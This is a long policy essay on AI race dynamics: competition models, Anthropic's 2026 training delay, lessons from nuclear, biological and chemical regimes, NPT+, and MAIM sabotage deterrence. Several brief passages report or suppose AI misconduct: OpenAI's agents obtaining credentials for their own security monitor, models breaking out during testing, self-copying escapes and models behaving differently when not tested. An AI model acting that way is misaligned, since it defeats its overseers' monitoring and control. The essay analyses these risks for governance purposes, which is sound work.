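| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 5.0% | 28 months | 53% |
| One rule for all labs | 0.25% | 69 months | 6% |

The absolute risk levels deserve little weight, because Gan takes the 75% risk for three labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fits the strength of the contest to an assumed pace of research. If the starting risk is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. The pattern of reductions is more useful. From 75%, removing one of the three labs lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, and putting the remaining two under a common rule lowers it by another 47. A single lab would behave like labs under a common rule, since it has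 no rival to take the prize from and bears all the danger it creates.

Most of the benefit of having fewer developers therefore comes when the number falls from two to one. A nonproliferation regime agreed between the United States and China cannot achieve that, because both countries would keep their developers.

Other measures could also weaken the contest without excluding competitors. If a head start mattered half as much, three racing labs would have a 49% chance of catastrophe in Gan's model, slightly lower than the 53% for two labs. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real publication is late and incomplete, and that it reaches foreign rivals. A misuse regime restricts publication because it could also reach terrorists, but this restriction keeps each lab's discoveries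 from the others and so preserves the head start they are racing for.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues mostly found races safer when competitors know less about where they stand, which would favour a secretive regime. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model to races partly decided by luck. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut their precautions drastically when they learn they are close. The first effect is stronger unless a small lead almost guarantees victory, so public knowledge is usually safer than private knowledge.

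Secrecy also makes it harder for two firms to slow down together. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm can see the other's capabilities and respond. If capabilities stay hidden until a product is released, a firm that breaks a slowdown can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the same two economists found that two firms push the technology to a dangerous level even when each sees the other perfectly, and push it further when information arrives late.

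Tighter security around the two remaining developers could therefore offset some of the benefit of having only two. Confidential inspections would reduce this problem if they let rivals learn enough about each other's progress without learning how to copy it.

### What a protected lead does to those who hold it

Advocates of exclusion can answer that a leader with no rival close behind has time to stop and check. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of this idea, safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability exceeds the level that research has made safe. In the cautious equilibrium, the leader builds a lead of a chosen size, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. The firm behind always races. Chip controls that slowed that firm would let the leader pause for longer.

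Leaders pause only when the danger is high enough compared with their profits. When the danger is low, firms race. In between, either outcome is possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers a little evidence that people behave this way. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. Unsafe moves also brought a larger immediate payoff but added to the player's own risk of a setback. Players who were behind chose the unsafe move more often, and players who were ahead chose it less often. However, the data supported neither preregistered hypothesis, and the researchers found this pattern only in a later exploratory analysis. The effect of being ahead barely reached statistical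 significance in one version of the analysis and missed it in another. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster would affect both competitors.

If the pattern is real, a lead makes the leader more careful and the follower less so. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, the follower's reaction depends on how far behind and how hostile it is. A country that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, gambles on a risky technology only if it catches up. A hostile country that is fairly close behind cuts corners because that is its only chance of winning, so the shared risk falls if it draws level. China's developers are capable, and its relations with the United States are poor, so controls that kept China slightly behind might be worse than either a very long lead or none. A leader could also try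 to bargain with the follower. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the country behind gives up one kind of technology and receives other discoveries in return.

If a regime bars newcomers, winning also becomes more valuable because the winner faces less competition afterwards, and this gives the remaining labs more reason to race. In Gan's formula, two labs with the baseline prize demand a hazard reduction of 5.0% before they accept a month's delay. As the prize grows without limit, that figure approaches 8.0%, almost the 8.3% for three labs with the baseline prize. A large enough prize could cancel nearly all the benefit of removing a competitor.

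Fewer developers also means fewer people who might notice a mistake. A lone developer would have no rival whose disclosure could prompt it to check its own records, as OpenAI's prompted Anthropic. However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing itself promotes secrecy and makes public debate about the risks harder. A government might struggle to stop the one or two companies on which its economy and armed forces depended, especially if those companies held the only systems able to judge their safety claims. Gan's single lab bears all the danger it creates, but only as a loss to its owners, and everyone else's losses are not counted. *The Suicide Region* (2025) concludes that a race stops only when developers themselves bear the losses from ruin, and a monopoly does not make them do so.

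### How leaders used their leads in late 2026

Anthropic is the clearest recent example of a leading company slowing down by choice. In November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By that reckoning, Anthropic was willing to give up between an eighth and a quarter of a typical American lead over China.

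The effect on dangerous capabilities looks much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones these capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The company postponed one training run but did not stop its research, so most of the work that leads to stronger models continued.

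AI also speeds up the research that continues during a delay. At the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR estimated for Anthropic in November, researchers do in six weeks what would have taken them more than eleven without AI. Some of that speed can benefit safety research, and Anthropic said that it delayed the run to improve security and alignment, not to hold back capabilities. The two to three days therefore measure only how long the delay postponed the danger. Nobody has published a comparable estimate of how much better prepared the company will be when the danger arrives.

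Anthropic also agreed to try waiting 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors. Lifland expects that such a wait, if the company kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants legislation to require, would delay it by about two months. Both estimates are medians of very wide ranges. They suggest that a leading developer gains more time from its lead by not using its best models for research than by postponing a single training run.

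In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive concedes that a leading company can set an example that others copy, but also makes the whole field move faster (Amodei 2026). He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. On this view, the lead over China limits how long American developers can wait, and export controls let them wait longer.

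Lifland agrees that the lead is short but draws the opposite conclusion. Making superintelligent AI safe would probably take many years of slower development, and a lead of less than a year is too short for that. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

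Others doubt that the rivalry leaves so little choice. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, deny that the competition with China is a race or is worth running as one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the argument that each side should race whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. It replies that one country's racing makes the other more likely to race, a drawback that this argument leaves out.

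Gan's figures suggest that restraint by one party helps a little. When one of three labs slows to the pace the common rule would set, the others cut the share of compute they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. The model covers competing companies, though, and a government that fears for its security might not slow down at all. Anthropic's six weeks are too short to show how China would respond to a real pause.

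### When the argument holds

Having fewer developers reduces the risk of a *developer accident* if the regime excludes some that could cause a catastrophe, if their failures would have had different causes, and if the remaining developers do not become much more careless. A regime that only keeps AI from terrorists does not meet the first condition. One that also kept frontier chips from a dozen states with ambitious national projects might meet it, and the gain could be large. The remaining developers would still need outside inspection to replace the scrutiny that competitors used to provide.

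In a *signatory race*, the number of developers matters less than whether any rivals remain. Exclusion could stop the race by leaving a single developer, which would concentrate enormous power, or by putting one developer so far ahead that the others gave up. American companies' leads over one another and over China are much too short to make rivals give up. If two hostile and closely matched signatories remain, exclusion may improve safety only modestly, and in Polborn's model it can reduce safety.

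Keeping new developers out becomes more useful once the remaining ones accept a common limit on their pace. If newcomers could enter, each developer would fear being overtaken by one outside the agreement while it waited. A nonproliferation regime would reduce that risk and the number of parties that have to agree, but the remaining developers would still have to negotiate the limit.

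## What the nuclear, biological and chemical regimes did about their own members

Governments have restricted nuclear, biological and chemical weapons for decades, but rules about who may hold something dangerous have mostly not made the holders careful. States and scientists wrote separate rules about accidents, and in the nuclear case they did so only after a disaster.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

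The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and divides its 191 parties into nuclear-weapon states and all others. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. They may not hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. The other parties may not make or acquire such weapons. In return, all parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those that have the technology undertake to share it.

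Article III contains the checks. Each state without nuclear weapons accepts safeguards, which are inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that it does not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. An inspector at a fuel plant works much like an auditor and calculates

$$\text{missing} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}$$

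Suppose a plant had 500 kilograms of plutonium at the last count, received 100, shipped 80 and now holds 512. Eight kilograms are missing, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. A reactor with accurate accounts would pass inspection even if its emergency cooling system were broken, because the inspector doesn't have to check whether the equipment works. The word "safety" does not appear in the treaty.

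The five nuclear-weapon states don't have to accept even these inspections, though each has opened some civil sites voluntarily. Their main duty as holders is in Article VI, which requires all parties to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date and on disarmament. The article sets no numerical targets or fixed deadline, and nobody inspects compliance. World stockpiles grew from roughly 38,000 warheads in 1970 to about 70,000 in 1986. They have since fallen to around 12,000, mostly because Washington and Moscow made separate agreements and the Cold War ended.

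The last of those agreements, New START, expired in February 2026. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, points out that American and Russian arsenals now have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972, and argues that none of the five can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament. The five would dispute his reading, and Article VI is so vague that such disputes are hard to settle.

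In May 2026 the treaty's five-yearly review conference failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that negotiators had already dropped several commitments from the draft, including a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the five nuclear-weapon states not to assume that other states will keep their commitments if the five neglect their own. Any party can leave the treaty on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

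The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has limited the spread of nuclear weapons fairly well. Only nine states have them today, and three of those, India, Pakistan and Israel, never joined the treaty. An AI regime that matched this record would do a great deal to keep outsiders from acquiring dangerous AI. If it also copied Article VI, its leading members would promise the others little more than to negotiate limits on their own AI.

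### Reactor safety came later

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that obliges a state to tell its neighbours and the IAEA "forthwith" about an accident whose radiation may cross a border. The duty in the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law text, 1986) covers reactors "wherever located", fuel plants, waste and several other activities, but not weapons. A state "may" report other accidents, and the five nuclear-weapon states have all declared that they would voluntarily report those involving weapons.

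The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994, 24 years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. The IAEA described it as the first international legal instrument to deal directly with the safety of nuclear power plants. It covers only civil plants on land. The *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) requires each government to license its plants, test emergency plans, and keep the regulator separate from anyone who promotes nuclear power. If operators can't bring an old plant up to standard, the government should plan to close it, though it may consider the country's energy needs in deciding when.

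Nobody inspects or punishes a government that neglects these duties. The preamble calls the treaty an "incentive Convention", and the incentive is peer review. According to the IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024), each government writes a report on its own nuclear safety every three years. The others send written questions at least four months before a joint meeting, the government answers at least one month before it, and they discuss the report at the meeting in private. The IAEA publishes the reports unless a government objects.

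Japan had been a party to the convention for more than fourteen years when three reactors at Fukushima melted down in 2011. Its regulator was still part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, an arrangement governments are supposed to avoid under the convention. Other governments could question Japan about this but could not make it change, and it set up an independent regulator only in 2012. Peer review can spread good practice among governments that want to learn, and it makes them explain themselves to neighbours who would be harmed by an accident. It does little to change a government content with its own arrangements, so it would probably not restrain a signatory in an AI race.

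The IAEA now both inspects for diversion of nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and serves as the secretariat for the Convention on Nuclear Safety. One institution can evidently help control possession and oversee safety, but governments had to give the IAEA its safety role separately, and they gave it much less power in that role.

### An accident with permitted weapons

Neither safety convention requires anything of states that handle nuclear weapons carelessly, and careless handling has nearly caused a catastrophe. On 24 January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. According to The Commercial Dispatch's *U.S. came close to nuclear disaster in 1961* (2013), one bomb's parachute opened and its trigger mechanisms engaged, as they would have if the crew had meant to use it. Both bombs were in the "safe" position,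 but the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Issues, 1957-1986* (2014) explains, from a declassified laboratory report, that the force of the crash started mechanical steps that normally needed a person.

Parker F. Jones, who supervised weapons safety at Sandia National Laboratories, wrote that three of the four safety devices had failed and that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a disaster. Arms Control Wonk (2013), a blog on nuclear policy, quotes Jones's memo and explains that the bombs were in the air because the Pentagon kept armed bombers flying around the clock, so that a surprise Soviet attack could not destroy them on the ground. The flights continued after Goldsboro and after another B-52 crashed on the Spanish coast in 1966. The Pentagon ended them only after a third crash, in Greenland in January 1968.

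No outsider touched these weapons. Their lawful owner accepted a higher risk of an accident because it feared falling behind a rival. An AI developer makes the same choice when it skips tests in a race. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature a few months after the Greenland crash, too late to prevent any of the three accidents, but it would not have prevented them even if it had existed in 1961. The United States had given no weapon to anyone, and Article III does not provide for inspections of American bombers.

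### Biological weapons and laboratory safety

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans every party, including the superpowers, from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. On paper, it therefore restrains its members far more than the nuclear treaty does, but it has no inspectors. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that the great powers signed because they could do without these weapons, which could harm their own side and added little to a nuclear arsenal. The signatories thought verification was impossible and did not regard cheating as a critical threat.

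The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had been responsible. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson later mapped the victims' movements and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the same day.

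The convention gave the Soviet army an extra reason to hide the leak, because admitting it would have exposed an illegal programme. An AI treaty could have the same effect. A developer that secretly broke a limit on training would be reluctant to warn anyone that the resulting model had escaped, just when a fast warning would matter most. A ban on dangerous development therefore needs inspectors, or a promise of leniency for those who report an accident quickly.

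Laboratory safety developed outside the convention. Specialists distinguish *biosafety*, which protects people from germs, from *biosecurity*, which prevents the theft or misuse of germs. In 1975, the year the convention took effect, scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, which they had suspended beforehand. Emery-Xu and colleagues credit the meeting with shaping the field's later standards, but they point out that its organisers wanted research to resume with safeguards, and that it relied on professional reputation for enforcement, which could not restrain anyone who didn't care what other scientists thought.

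Governments later adopted graded containment levels, with the strictest for viruses such as Ebola. Laboratories need containment as well as locks because researchers can infect themselves by accident. In 2003 and 2004, researchers at authorised laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing caught SARS. Better background checks would not have prevented these accidents.

A single regulator can still cover both theft and accidents. The US Select Agent Program, which registers laboratories that hold the most dangerous germs and toxins, requires security checks on staff and a plan for containing these materials. An inspector can check the locks and the air filters on the same visit, which makes the program a closer model for inspecting an AI developer than nuclear safeguards are.

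### Chemical exports, non-state actors and loose weapons

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal leaked a toxic gas that killed thousands of people. Six months later, governments responding to Iraq's use of chemical weapons held the first meeting of the Australia Group. The group is an informal arrangement for coordinating export controls on materials that could be used to make chemical weapons, and it later added biological weapons. A company needs a licence to export a listed chemical, but the group has no rules on how safely factories make it.

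The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does restrain its members. The United States and Russia had to destroy their declared stockpiles under international inspection, and the United States finished in 2023. The convention also requires states to give the highest priority to people's safety when they move, store and destroy these weapons, although each state follows its own safety standards. Governments can therefore regulate both possession and safety in one treaty. But the safety duty applies to weapons that states are getting rid of, and leaves ordinary chemical plants to other laws.

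UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, comes closest to the AI regime that officials now describe. It requires every state to pass and enforce laws that stop non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It defines a non-state actor as anyone not acting under a state's lawful authority. A government applying this definition to AI would have to act against a criminal gang but could leave a licensed company alone, however recklessly the company behaved.

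In *Unleashing AI for Peace*, Pan and Cheng (2025) want states to affirm that the resolution covers AI that could help non-state actors build such weapons. They think nuclear-style inspections cannot prevent this use of AI, because anyone can run an open model locally. They therefore propose adding a global tax on AI products, based on how much each product could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Companies could reduce what they owe by adding safeguards or helping to fight proliferation. The tax would at least apply to lawful developers, whom the resolution does not reach. But under their proposal, a company would pay nothing extra for a model that was likely to escape, so governments would have to measure that risk and tax it too. Such a tax would be very unreliable, because it is difficult to test how a model behaves when it does not detect a test.

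Rivals have also worked together to keep weapons away from outsiders. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, the US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to pay for securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. The Nunn–Lugar programme helped to deactivate more than 7,000 nuclear warheads and to remove all those left in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Some of the money was spent on preventing accidents, for instance on protective containers for warheads in transit. The measures against theft also improved safety somewhat, because warheads moved by train need protection from both thieves and crashes.

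Nunn–Lugar did not limit what the United States itself could build. It also depended on unusual circumstances, since Russia was short of money and both governments feared that unpaid guards might sell weapons. Russia let the main agreement lapse in 2013, when it no longer needed the help. China is not short of money for AI security, so an American offer to pay for it would be much less persuasive. Exchanging methods for guarding model weights or containing models might appeal more.

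### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Rules about possession did not produce a general safety rule in any of these cases unless somebody decided to write one. That lesson should carry over to AI, because it concerns what governments ask inspectors to check, which depends little on the technology. Other lessons carry over less well.

| Feature | Nuclear material | Dangerous germs | AI model weights |
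|---|---|---|---|
| Can a thief copy it? | No | Yes, by growing more | Yes, almost for free |
| Can it act towards a goal? | No | No | Yes, when someone runs it as an agent |
| Can an escape grow by itself? | No, and radioactivity fades | Yes, if it spreads between people | Possibly, if copies find computers to run on |
| Who mostly develops it? | Governments and regulated utilities | Public and private laboratories | Companies |

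Copying AI models mainly weakens a regime's controls on outsiders. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that intelligence agencies can see a country moving centrifuges and reactor fuel, but little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it. They also point out that no technical step separates peaceful AI from harmful AI the way enriching uranium to bomb grade separates a weapons programme from a power station. An AI regime would therefore probably be less successful than the nuclear treaty at keeping the technology from outsiders, and would have to rely more on how developers behave before a release.

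OpenAI's agents gained access to credentials for the company's own security monitor, so an inspector of an AI developer must consider that the model, as well as its owner, might interfere with the evidence. Nuclear safeguards provide no experience of this problem, because plutonium does not move unless a person moves it.

AI accidents could also spread much further. Chernobyl's fallout drifted across Europe but did not multiply, and the Sverdlovsk outbreak ended because anthrax rarely passes from one person to another. An AI agent that kept copying itself would spread more like a contagious virus. Governments wrote a safety convention after Chernobyl, but they might not get the chance to write one after an accident of this kind. Reviews every three years would also be far too slow for developers who release several models a year.

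AI is easier to regulate in one respect, because companies build most of the notable models and a government can license, inspect and fine a company. Other states could never do that to the American air force. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models from companies in 2023 and two from governments, though they see the role of companies as an obstacle because controls have to cover many more actors. The 1994 nuclear convention already works through the companies that hold operating licences, and a similar AI convention could require a regulator independent of the ministry promoting AI. The advantage would shrink if governments took over frontier development.

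### NPT+

The most careful attempt to adapt the nuclear treaty to AI is the "NPT+" proposal by Emery-Xu and colleagues. A few states would keep the most advanced AI, stop it from spreading, and agree on norms for its use, while everyone else would get some economic compensation. For example, outsiders could use the best models through an online service while the weights stay with the developer.

They consider NPT+ the most feasible international option because it leaves the great powers with what they have. Members would also gain less from cheating. The tenth country to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power much less than the first, so a breach that lets in one more minor state is tolerable. Inspectors could follow goods across borders without examining what each great power does at home.

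The proposal still has the problems of older regimes. Excluded states resent the cost, companies want to sell to them, and great powers overlook violations by their friends. According to the paper, these pressures are likely to grow when the danger seems to recede.

NPT+ makes development safe only if the remaining members eventually have little reason to take further risks. Nuclear weapons met this condition to some extent. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each strike back after a surprise attack, another thousand warheads added little, and they could agree on cuts. AI might follow the same course if researchers found a reliable way to align a class of systems and nobody gained much by building systems outside that class. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that NPT+ is "insufficient" if each more powerful system continues to bring an advantage, because competition among its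 members will eventually produce a disaster. Klyman and Piliero say that AI differs from nuclear weapons partly because its advantages do not level off, and nothing in the race of 2026 suggests that developers think they have reached a plateau.

Norms that cover only the use of AI leave a further gap. A norm against letting AI launch nuclear weapons, for example, would apply when an armed force deployed a system, but the break-ins of 2026 happened during testing, before anyone had put the models to their intended use. To cover accidents at developers, the members' norms would have to extend to training and testing. Drawing on the older conventions, they could include immediate notice of an escape, tested emergency plans and an independent regulator. Klyman and Piliero add a naval precedent, the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies gave notice of dangerous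 manoeuvres. AI powers could likewise give notice of serious incidents and the start of large training runs. The obvious first step would be a channel between Washington and Beijing.

### Why inspecting the great powers is hard

Emery-Xu and colleagues prefer NPT+ as a starting point partly because they doubt that great powers would accept verifiable limits on their own development. An inspection system protects a state only if other states can find a violation and stop it before the cheater gains a decisive advantage:

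$$t_{\text{discovery}} + t_{\text{response}} < t_{\text{breakout}}$$

If a secret training run took six months to produce such an advantage and inspectors found it after four, governments that needed another three months to respond would be a month too late. Detecting a run in time gets harder every year because better training methods let the same forbidden run use fewer chips, so inspectors have to search for smaller data centres.

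Ordinary treaties rely on the threat of later retaliation, but a state that won an AI race outright might not have to face any. Inspectors could also expose secrets. A government can let others count its missiles without making them useless, but a cyber weapon loses most of its value when an opponent knows about it. Finally, Emery-Xu and colleagues worry that a cap on development would keep competitors close together, which could make each more tempted to cheat or cut corners.

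They support their doubts with history, finding no clear case in which major powers stopped developing a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The superpowers limited missile defences by treaty when the defences did not work well, and the United States withdrew when they began to look viable. The 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in space limited their deployment rather than their development, and few planners wanted such weapons.

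The record is a little better than this suggests. Their list of arms-control treaties includes the Chemical Weapons Convention, with its intrusive inspections, and the 1987 INF Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles and inspected each other's sites. Both states had other weapons to rely on, so neither treaty contradicts the narrower claim. But AI developers may have substitutes too. A government that gave up fully automated AI research could still use human researchers with AI assistance, and would keep its existing models for the economy and the armed forces. The precedents would then be relevant, but only if the limit covered just the most dangerous ways of building AI. Because the substitute is slower, a government that adopted it alone could lose a race, so both sides would have to accept it at the same time.

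Cheating may also be less attractive than it was with nuclear weapons, because a secretly built AI system that escapes control threatens its builder as well as the other side. That danger deters cheating only if the builder believes in it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect officials in a race to accept a substantial risk of losing control, and the Pentagon kept its armed bombers flying for seven years after the Goldsboro crash, even though the danger was to Americans.

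Technology might reduce the need for trust. Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss a system in which a large training run could start only if several governments supplied their keys, much as two officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile. Each government would need to study the system to be sure that the others could not bypass it, but that knowledge could help someone break it. The system also would not prevent training in an undeclared data centre.

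McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, considers how AI controls could begin without full verification. One power would voluntarily take a step to reduce risk and keep pressing the others to match it, an approach known from the Cold War as graduated reciprocation. McNamara thinks the European Union might be the most likely to go first because it cares less about military advantage than the United States or China does. But the EU is also weak in AI and has little to give up, so its example would put only modest pressure on the leaders.

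If governments cannot discover a dangerous project quickly enough, they can still try to respond faster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest putting an internationally run AI project where any major power could strike it, and they think a treaty might also keep national data centres visible and vulnerable to attack. Each state could then stop a dangerous project without waiting for an inspector's report or a vote.

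## Threatening to sabotage a signatory's dangerous project

Hendrycks and colleagues base their plan for the great powers, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on this ability to strike. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still retaliate. Under MAIM, a government that tries to dominate its rivals through AI should expect them to sabotage the project before it succeeds, which gives it less reason to start.

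The plan needs this threat because its nonproliferation measures don't restrict a superpower's own project. The three authors reject a voluntary moratorium because they doubt that states could enforce it, and they reject an American drive for a monopoly because they expect it to provoke hostile reactions. They say they don't advocate attacks. In their view, states will threaten sabotage anyway, and clearer rules would make the threats less dangerous.

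### What the governments have to believe

A rival has two reasons to fear a project that automates AI research. If the United States ran one and kept control of the result, it might gain weapons that could disarm China. If it lost control, the system could threaten China too. So China would want to stop the project even if it believed every American promise about peaceful use. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that even America's allies would have good reason to worry that the United States would lose control.

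Rivals must also be able to detect the project for the threat to work. Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals can, because frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja also described security at most AI companies in 2025 as "remarkably lax".

Rivals must also be able to disable a project once they detect it. The concentration of hardware makes this easier too. So does the fragile supply chain for the best chips, which Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could block for months or years.

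Attacking a superpower's project could start a war, so rivals have to accept that risk. The strategy tries to reduce it with an escalation ladder of responses, from spying and covert sabotage, to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, to wider hostilities. Starting near the bottom lets a rival show it is serious while giving the builder time to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose putting data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

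Finally, the builder has to believe all this before it commits to the project. So governments would tell one another which projects they could not tolerate, above all those that use many AI systems to do AI research without people.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates how likely such a chain is to hold if the United States leads (ASI means artificial superintelligence). Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then set American AI back by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that the chain holds. The figures are one researcher's guesses, and Delaney treats them as largely independent. Even at 80% for each step, the overall chance would be only about 50%.

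### Why losing the project may not be enough

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, object that a determined builder has little to lose by defying the threat. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try to finish it.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance that the project survives sabotage, *G* the value of success, *c* the project's cost, *D* any further damage the rivals inflict if they stop it, and *A* the value of the builder's best alternative. The builder goes ahead if

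$$pG - (1-p)D - c > A$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth $10 trillion and the project costs $100 billion.

| What the builder faces | How often sabotage must succeed to deter it |
|---|---|
| It loses only the project, and its alternative is to give up | More than 99% of the time |
| It also suffers $10 trillion of other damage | About 50% |
| It loses only the project, but rivals would tolerate a slower method worth $9 trillion after costs | About 9% |

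If rivals threaten only the project and offer no alternative, their sabotage has to be almost perfect. MIRI, the institute where Barnett and Scher work, doubts in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that it can be. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly. MIRI admits that the sample is small.

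Rivals could make up for weak sabotage by threatening other damage, as in the table's second row. MIRI thinks MAIM would probably have to rely on such threats, which would make it far more likely to cause a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja's reply fits the third row. They want to steer states away from especially risky methods, so the threat can be useful without stopping all development. A builder that can use AI-assisted human researchers without facing sabotage has much less reason to risk full automation. How well this works depends on how close the two methods are in value to the builder. A government that expected full automation to bring permanent superiority would value the slower method at far less than $9 trillion.

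The threat is also aimed at governments, but companies do most AI development. To comply, the US government would need the power to stop a company's internal research. The export directive it used against Anthropic in June 2026 did not cover such research.

### Recognising a bid for dominance in time

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, focuses on detection. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter just as much and are harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed much less computing power than competing American models. A rival could miss such a breakthrough. It could also see chips stockpiled for an ordinary cloud service and wrongly conclude that their owner was racing to superintelligence.

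False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose analysts examine 1,000 suspicious projects, of which 50 are real bids for dominance. If they recognise 90% of the real bids and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless projects, they raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. About two-thirds of the attacks based on those alarms would hit a harmless project.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Poor visibility would make governments fear their rivals either way, but a government that has prepared attacks and promised to use them may act on a false alarm sooner than one that hasn't. Hendrycks and Khoja's better reply is the escalation ladder, since mistaken minor sabotage does less harm than a mistaken missile strike.

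Even with perfect information, countries would still have to decide when to act. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a nuclear launch is a single unmistakable event, whereas a country can approach superintelligence in steps so small that none seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threshold can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be.

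This works for a state that wants to stay well clear of the line, but less well when ordinary progress leads towards it. METR estimated that AI had made research at Anthropic 1.9 times as fast, but people still took part, so it was not the full automation that Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter. If the factor rose to three and then to ten, no particular month would stand out as the one when the line was crossed. A company could also keep a few people nominally in charge to stay on the permitted side.

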